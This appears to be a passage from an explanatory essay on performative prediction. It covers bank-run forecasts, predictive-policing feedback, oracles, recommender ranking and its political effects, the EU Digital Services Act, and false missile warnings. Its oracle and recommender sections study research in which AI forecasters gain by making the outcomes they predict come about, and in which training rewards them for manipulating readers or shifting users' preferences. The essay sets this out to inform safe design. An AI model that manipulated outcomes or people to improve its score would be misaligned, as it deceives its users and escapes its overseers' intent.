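Machine learning usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on the model. Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, or in the simplest case for the forecast itself, and *D*(*θ*) describes the cases that turn up once people are acting on it. If *Z* is one such case and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the model's loss, meaning how badly it does on that case, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

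PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Because *θ* appears in both places, a model can lower this risk by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict.

When the data shift, developers usually retrain. Each new model minimises the average loss on the data that the previous one produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

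*ε* < *γ* / *β*

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in *θ*. The curvature *γ* sets a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best model. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If *ε* is at or above *γ*/*β*, retraining can fail to converge. For squared error, (*y* − *θ*)², both *γ* and *β* equal 2, so the condition for convergence is *ε* < 1.

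Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes a monthly forecast *θ* of how many thousand customers will withdraw their savings from a bank. The actual number, also in thousands, averages 10 + 0.5*θ*. With no forecast (*θ* = 0), 10,000 customers would withdraw, and every extra thousand in the forecast scares another 500 into withdrawing. Each month the newspaper sets the forecast to the previous month's average. The table also shows what happens if the coefficient on *θ* is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

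| Times retrained | Forecast (effect 0.5) | Outcome (effect 0.5) | Forecast (effect 1.2) | Outcome (effect 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 321.5 | 395.8 |

With an effect of 0.5, the forecast settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecast is now accurate on average, but the bank loses 10,000 more customers a month than it would have without the forecast. At another bank, 20,000 customers a month might be leaving for reasons unrelated to any forecast, and an accurate forecaster there would have the same record, so measuring accuracy can't reveal this harm.

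With an effect of 1.2, the forecast grows until the bank runs out of customers. The only stable value is −50, an impossible number of customers, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. Somebody would at least notice the growing errors. The milder effect is harder to notice, because retraining removes the errors that would reveal it.

To measure the effect, the newspaper could publish forecasts for only a randomly chosen group of banks and compare their withdrawals with those at the other banks. This is harder for a forecast about a whole country, which has no comparison group.

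### Feedback in predictive policing

A prediction can also change the record of an outcome without changing the outcome. Some police forces use software such as PredPol to choose where officers patrol. Officers record the crimes they come across, and if the software is trained on those records, its new predictions depend partly on where its earlier predictions sent officers.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback with an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run share of visits to each depends on the starting balls and on luck. When an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A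 and 11% of visits to B, the share of visits going to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. This happens because each visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes later visits to B more likely.

This is a proof about the very long run. If we start with one ball of each colour and ignore luck, B still gets only about 78% of the visits after the officer has found a million crimes there. The shift is faster when the differences are larger or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug-crime rates that would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first area was getting nearly all of them.

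Crimes that residents report don't depend on where officers go, so including them weakens the loop. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the visits, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. The error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police visit an area 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations this brought patrols close to the correct shares, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. But the software then discards most of what officers find in the areas they visit most.

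Field evidence is more mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly gave officers a map from either the software or a human analyst each day. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. On the software's days, arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled inside the target areas, and arrests per crime didn't rise.

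The trial's software used reported burglaries and car crimes rather than arrests, which avoids much of the feedback loop in the urn model. PredPol's founders ran the study, according to the AI Incident Database. The trial compared two ways of targeting patrols over a period of months, so it couldn't show what either does over several years.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied another large American jurisdiction, where PredPol's list of crimes changed in November 2019. The software kept computing the old target areas without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 target areas. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, and racial disparities in arrests increased.

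The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the next forecast should send fewer officers to the same place. If patrols mostly uncover traffic offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, a program that learned from those offences would send more officers there.

Hot-spot policing, the older alternative, sends officers to places with high past crime and has a similar problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. They also describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots wherever victims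 reported less crime, regardless of how much crime occurred.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol's actual predictions and found that, in Los Angeles, the neighbourhoods where the software recommended the most patrol time were disproportionately poor and Latino. The analysis can't separate the effect of feedback from that of differences in reported crime. The studies in this section prove the loop for a simple model, show it in simulations, and find that patrols change recorded crime in practice, but none followed a full loop in a city for years.

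### How an accurate oracle could favour a bank run

Nobody designed PredPol to influence its own data. A more worrying possibility is that training rewards a system for such influence. Researchers have discussed this mostly for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People ask an oracle questions in order to act on the answers, so it can affect events even though its limits make it seem safe.

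Developers could train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. For a yes-or-no question, the quadratic rule gives 2*q* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the reported probability of "yes" and *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 1. Honesty is guaranteed to earn the best expected score only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

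In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what happens without that assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome once the forecast is public. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and a formula gives the actual probability of a run after publication. The table applies the quadratic rule to that formula.

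| Published probability | Resulting probability | Honest? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | No | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | No | 0.89 |

The score rewards predictable outcomes as well as honesty, so a forecast of 60% scores badly even though it is honest. The highest-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. This is a slight exaggeration, since the forecast makes a run about 95% likely. An honest forecast of 10% would probably have left the bank safe.

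Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For questions with two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. But its rewards for accuracy vary so much that a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

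They also ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects. The best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the effects were random, the error for real forecasts could be larger or smaller.

### Hidden incentives

A reward for influence matters only if training responds to it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a system learns as if the incentive weren't there. They built small tests to see which training methods leave such incentives hidden.

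In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both is best for the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained the ordinary way passed the test, because ordinary training corrects each prediction using only that prediction's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had made their later predictions easier tended to survive, and the programs often failed the test.

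In a second test, the program played a game against its own previous move. It could take a small reward at once or give it up for a larger one in the next round. The designers had set it to count only the current reward, yet population-based training often produced programs that gave up the small reward. A common learning method that doesn't use copies produced the same result in three of five runs. The policy in the main experiments was a single adjustable number, so it can't have been planning.

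Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. It made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and drove away some types of user faster.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between separate environments, so that a copy rarely benefited from changes it had made. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the recommender, and they concluded that other remedies were needed.

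Researchers have proved that scoring an oracle for accuracy can reward it for influencing what it predicts, and have shown in toy settings that some training methods find such rewards. It is still a conjecture that a large model trained on prediction would come to manipulate its readers. A developer can make this less likely by holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeating this leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, though the starting point may determine whether the oracle settles on a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run.

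### Oracles that gain nothing from being read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate people for a reward.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The reward is

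*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. An answer that persuades people earns nothing, so the best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. In their model this is a proof, provided that the oracle pursues only this reward and can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

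The first drawback is that a counterfactual oracle's forecasts become less accurate when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts, but when it published a forecast of 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after publication. In the earlier example with an effect of 0.5, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 10,000 withdrawals, and 15,000 customers would withdraw. A forecast of 20,000 would have been accurate, but it would have caused 10,000 extra withdrawals instead of 5,000.

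This kind of inaccuracy is an advantage in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, a counterfactual oracle could forecast how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the forecast, and residents who read it could then leave.

But the design needs some answers to stay hidden, and one of those could be the flood warning. If 1% of answers stay hidden, the oracle also gets only one scored example per 100 questions. When an answer stays hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The automatic system must also be able to check the answer, so if the question is whether a new drug works, somebody has to commit to testing the drug even if the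 oracle's answer stays hidden.

Users read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, but it can choose only from a short list of answers they consider safe. Like the email-sorting agent that could use only four labels, it has little room to persuade anyone. For example, it could name one company from a list of 32 but couldn't write a paragraph about why to invest in it.

The oracle's answers can still be self-fulfilling. If investors trust it, naming a company may be enough to raise that company's share price. Users therefore have to ask only questions where knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also have to score each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise two oracles that each send a harmless 5 bits could together send a 10-bit message that nobody had checked.

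Another approach, analysed by Boeken and colleagues, is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the number of Covid cases with and without social distancing. If the forecasts affect cases only by influencing which response people choose, the correct answers no longer depend on the forecasts. But ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward correct answers, because an oracle can influence that choice and nobody observes the outcome of the response people didn't choose.

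Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes giving a set of answers instead of one self-fulfilling value, and proves that a suitable set always exists. In the bank example, an answer that covered everything from 10% to 90% would not favor either outcome, but it would be of little use to a worried customer.

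### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents could escape human control. They propose building the most capable AI as a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that only predicts. It would help researchers and serve as a guardrail for other people's agents. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and separate software could block the patch if that chance was too high.

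*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, gives a formal argument for the central component, the Predictor. The Predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the evidence in the training data. The training statements come with context about their status as evidence, so the Predictor can learn that a person made a claim without taking the claim to be true. According to the paper, such a Predictor can honestly forecast what agents will do without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal.

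A second safeguard, which *AI Safety* (2026) calls consequence-invariant training, aims to keep the consequences of the Predictor's answers from affecting how training changes it. This targets the problem in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where programs survived because of the effects of their predictions.

The formal argument applies to a Predictor that approximates the posterior closely enough. It is still a conjecture that developers can train a very capable model to do this without hidden goals appearing. Krueger and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since adding a routine tuning method was enough to reveal an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. *AI Safety* supports the approach but calls for independent verification and operational controls.

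Honesty also wouldn't prevent the harm in the first bank example. The forecast of 20,000 withdrawals was honest, and the system that published it had no goals. A Scientist AI could do better, but only if the newspaper thought to ask it how many customers would leave with and without a published forecast.

### Whether tools stay tools

Anyone can build an agent out of an honest predictor. A short program could list 1,000 possible actions, ask the predictor which is most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out the top answer, and repeat. The predictor would still only be answering questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't rule out using its Predictor as part of an agentic system.

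According to an older argument about "tool AI", people will have strong reasons to build agents instead of tools. A tool that recommends trades has to wait for a person to approve them, while a competitor's agent can trade at once. Agents may also become more capable because they can choose what experiments to run and what information to look up. If so, companies that only offer tools will lose customers to those that offer agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents.

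This is an unproven economic conjecture. It is most convincing where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. Where one mistake could kill a patient or bankrupt a firm, customers may pay for a slower system that leaves the decision to them, and laws can require one. A predictor used as a guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents, since its value comes from checking them. It would still delay their work, and a company in a hurry could switch it off.

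## Recommenders that only rank

A recommender predicts which posts or videos a person will respond to, then sorts them by those predictions. The order affects the responses, because few people scroll far enough to click on the five-hundredth post. The ranking program can't write, edit or delete posts, so judged by its permissions it is among the most passive kinds of software.

### From candidate posts to retraining

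Platforms have to choose what to show because they hold far more than anyone can read. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred. Before ranking posts, the platform removes clearly illegal material, then collects candidates from accounts the user follows and from strangers.

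For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to respond in particular ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of response in April 2023, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The platform combines the predictions into a score:

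score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *p* is the chance of one kind of response, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that response. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed, with advertisements in between.

The weights a recommender gives its predictions can affect the ranking as much as the predictions themselves. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) notes that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A stranger's insulting political post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56. The post ranks above the photo, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

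The user's response then becomes training data for the next model. People often reply to a post because they object to it, but the reply still counts as engagement. Epstein and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values the users cared less about (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, who also tended to reply to posts at odds with their values.

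Epstein and colleagues suggest this could be a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm learns to show them more such posts. It resembles the retraining loop in the bank example, with replies instead of withdrawals. The researchers haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

### Hiding without deleting

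Moving a post down a feed can have nearly the same effect as removing it. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For one group of users, the extension moved these posts further down.

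Anyone who kept scrolling would eventually have reached the hostile posts, but this group's exposure to them was 91% lower than the comparison group's. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so participants were unlikely to see a post that dropped a few hundred places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site, "We didn't remove anything," and said they had been careful about this because of possible censorship concerns. Jia's description is accurate, but for a user who never scrolled that far, deleting the posts would have had the same effect.

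### Preferences that a recommender can move

Ranking may also change what people want to see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) treats a user's preferences as a state that the recommender can change. At step *t*, a list of numbers *u*ₜ describes the user's tastes and another list, *x*ₜ, describes the item they choose. Their engagement is the dot product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which is high when the item suits their tastes. The recommender shows a set of items, the user picks one, and the set influences the user's tastes at the next step.

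A recommender that optimises for the next click tries to maximise *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ for the current step only. One that optimises for long-run engagement tries to maximise the sum over many steps:

*u*₁ · *x*₁ + *u*₂ · *x*₂ + … + *u*ₙ · *x*ₙ

Later values of *u* depend on what the recommender showed earlier, so the recommender can raise the total by moving the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and the formula does not penalize this.

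For example, suppose a viewer clicks on half of the cooking videos they see. They click on only 30% of political videos at first, but each one they see raises that rate by two percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%.

| Videos shown | Expected clicks if all are about cooking | Expected clicks if all are about politics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 33.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 73.5 |

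A next-click recommender would show cooking videos indefinitely. A long-run recommender would show political videos, accepting fewer clicks for the first 20 videos to get more later, much as the programs in Krueger and colleagues' game gave up a small reward for a larger one. Optimising for the next click doesn't always prevent a recommender from changing what the viewer clicks on, though. If the viewer had started out clicking on 51% of political videos, the next-click recommender would have shown politics from the start and raised that rate to 80% by accident.

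Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds of recommender on simulated users. The table shows total engagement over a series of choices, then the value of the same choices according to the tastes the users started with and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
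| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the next-click one, but its users came to choose things they would earlier have found worthless. Adding a penalty for moving tastes away from the two baselines largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-run version. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

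All the users in this study were simulated. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable when they had certain tastes, to give the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The results show that long-run optimisation can exploit such an incentive where it exists. Carroll and colleagues write that nobody had yet measured how far real people's tastes move this way.

It is also not obvious which changes in taste are bad. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender has moved away from their starting tastes, and a random feed might never have shown them any opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines would penalise some harmless changes, and suggest using the baselines to flag recommenders for a closer look.

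A platform could do this before launching a recommender by training a model of users on records of what people saw and chose. In the simulation, such a model correctly rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, though it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score (8.9 instead of 6.3).

### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

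The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD), so the algorithm was not simply showing people the political tweets they wanted.

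Ranking by what people say they want has its own drawback, which is that it can filter out opposing views. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by the user's own ratings, the top ten expressed less anger. But this feed mainly lost tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The study had only about 20 tweets per user to rank, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

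An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found a similar pattern over a longer period. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. An engagement-based feed showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently.

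The third feed reduced the influence of the most prolific and extreme posters. It contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

### Experiments on political attitudes

A feed with angrier posts doesn't necessarily change anyone's opinions. Piccardi and colleagues tested whether it does in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants used X as usual for the first three days, before a browser extension began reordering feeds. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

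Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval, 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but both changes are small on a 100-point scale, and both intervals nearly reach zero. Reordering also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling when asked afterwards. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

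A longer experiment found an effect of similar size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. For instance, one moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from credible outlets. Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on a broader index of hostility was only 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 19 seconds more per day on X and about 22 seconds less on Facebook.

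The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance and found effects on three. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, at least one result would still have a 40% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, so the drop in hostility is less likely to be due to chance.

Both experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X was using in summer 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Some users had to change feeds and others kept the one they had, so the team could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

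Turning the algorithm on shifted users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

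### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known evidence against large political effects comes from the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Meta that switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes hadn't detectably changed up to three months later. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments with Meta, in which reducing posts from like-minded sources and reducing reshared posts also didn't change political attitudes.

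| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings towards the other party | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm to chronological | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Algorithm to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to algorithm | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
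| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | No effect on support for partisan violence |

These results conflict less than they appear to. The two experiments that switched the algorithm off agree with each other, and the study by Gauthier and colleagues suggests a likely reason: someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it helped them find, and a chronological feed shows posts from whoever a user follows. In that study, users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

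This explanation isn't certain. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose themselves. These participants were older and better educated than the others. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose their own settings may also react differently to new content.

A chronological feed is also not a neutral comparison. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have pulled attitudes in different directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, so their experiment had a better chance of finding an effect of hostility.

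The studies' results also differ partly because they measured different things. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a recent news story may be less settled. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and algorithms. Duration doesn't explain much, because the one-week experiment found an effect and the three-month one didn't.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people post. If angry posts get more attention, writers have a reason to produce more of them, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Reordering the feeds of a few thousand readers does not change this incentive. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone. That is plausible, but only a platform could test it, for example by changing the ranking for a whole country.

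### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover their recommenders, even those that only rank other people's posts. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing how they rank posts.

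These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user, and a chronological feed can satisfy this rule. The experiment on X suggests that such an option may do little for people who have used the algorithm for years. Most people also stay with the default, as 76% of the participants had.

The clearest test of the risk rules so far concerns TikTok. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design could harm users' well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The features at issue include infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission suggests that TikTok must redesign its core features and can't rely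 on optional controls for users. TikTok said it would contest the findings (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened the TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach preliminary findings. Also in 2024, it began investigating whether Meta's Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in minors, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described that case as ongoing in May 2026. A narrower part of the TikTok investigation, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. It is easier to check whether a platform discloses its advertisements than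 whether its recommender harms people.

The duty to assess risks makes the task easier for the Commission, which can show that TikTok's assessment was inadequate without proving how much harm the recommender caused. The amount of harm would be difficult to prove, since even large experiments disagree about effects. The weakness of this duty is that the platform writes the assessment and holds most of the data. Outside researchers can check some of its conclusions with browser extensions, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but their extension could reorder the feed only on X's website, not in a phone app.

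## Sensors and warning systems in nuclear deterrence

Missile-warning systems also only observe and report, but the people who receive their reports command nuclear weapons and may have only a few minutes to respond. Most nuclear-armed states try to deter attacks by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to hit back. A state with this assurance can wait to find out whether a warning is true, but if it doubts that enough weapons would survive, it has a reason to fire early.

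A passive system could contribute to a nuclear war by reporting an attack that isn't happening, or by becoming so good at finding a rival's weapons that the rival stops trusting its ability to retaliate after a first strike. False warnings have occurred, but the second danger is mostly strategic theory, since no two states have ever fought a nuclear war.

### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars on the ground then track the missile. The two methods rely on different physics, so officers can check one against the other. In 1980 most of the data went through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, which sent its analysis to three other command posts.

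Duty officers discussed anything unusual in a conference call. If it still looked dangerous, they held a second call with more senior people, and a third call would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the US Senate how many of these calls took place in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

| Type of call | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
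| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, as expected from the earlier base-rate calculation. One of the threat assessments began on 3 October 1979, when a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and falsely reported a missile launch. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, got a call at four in the morning about a submarine missile off Oregon. He said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

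Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars detected none and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute and ruled the warning false in under six minutes. Ten fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard, took off anyway.

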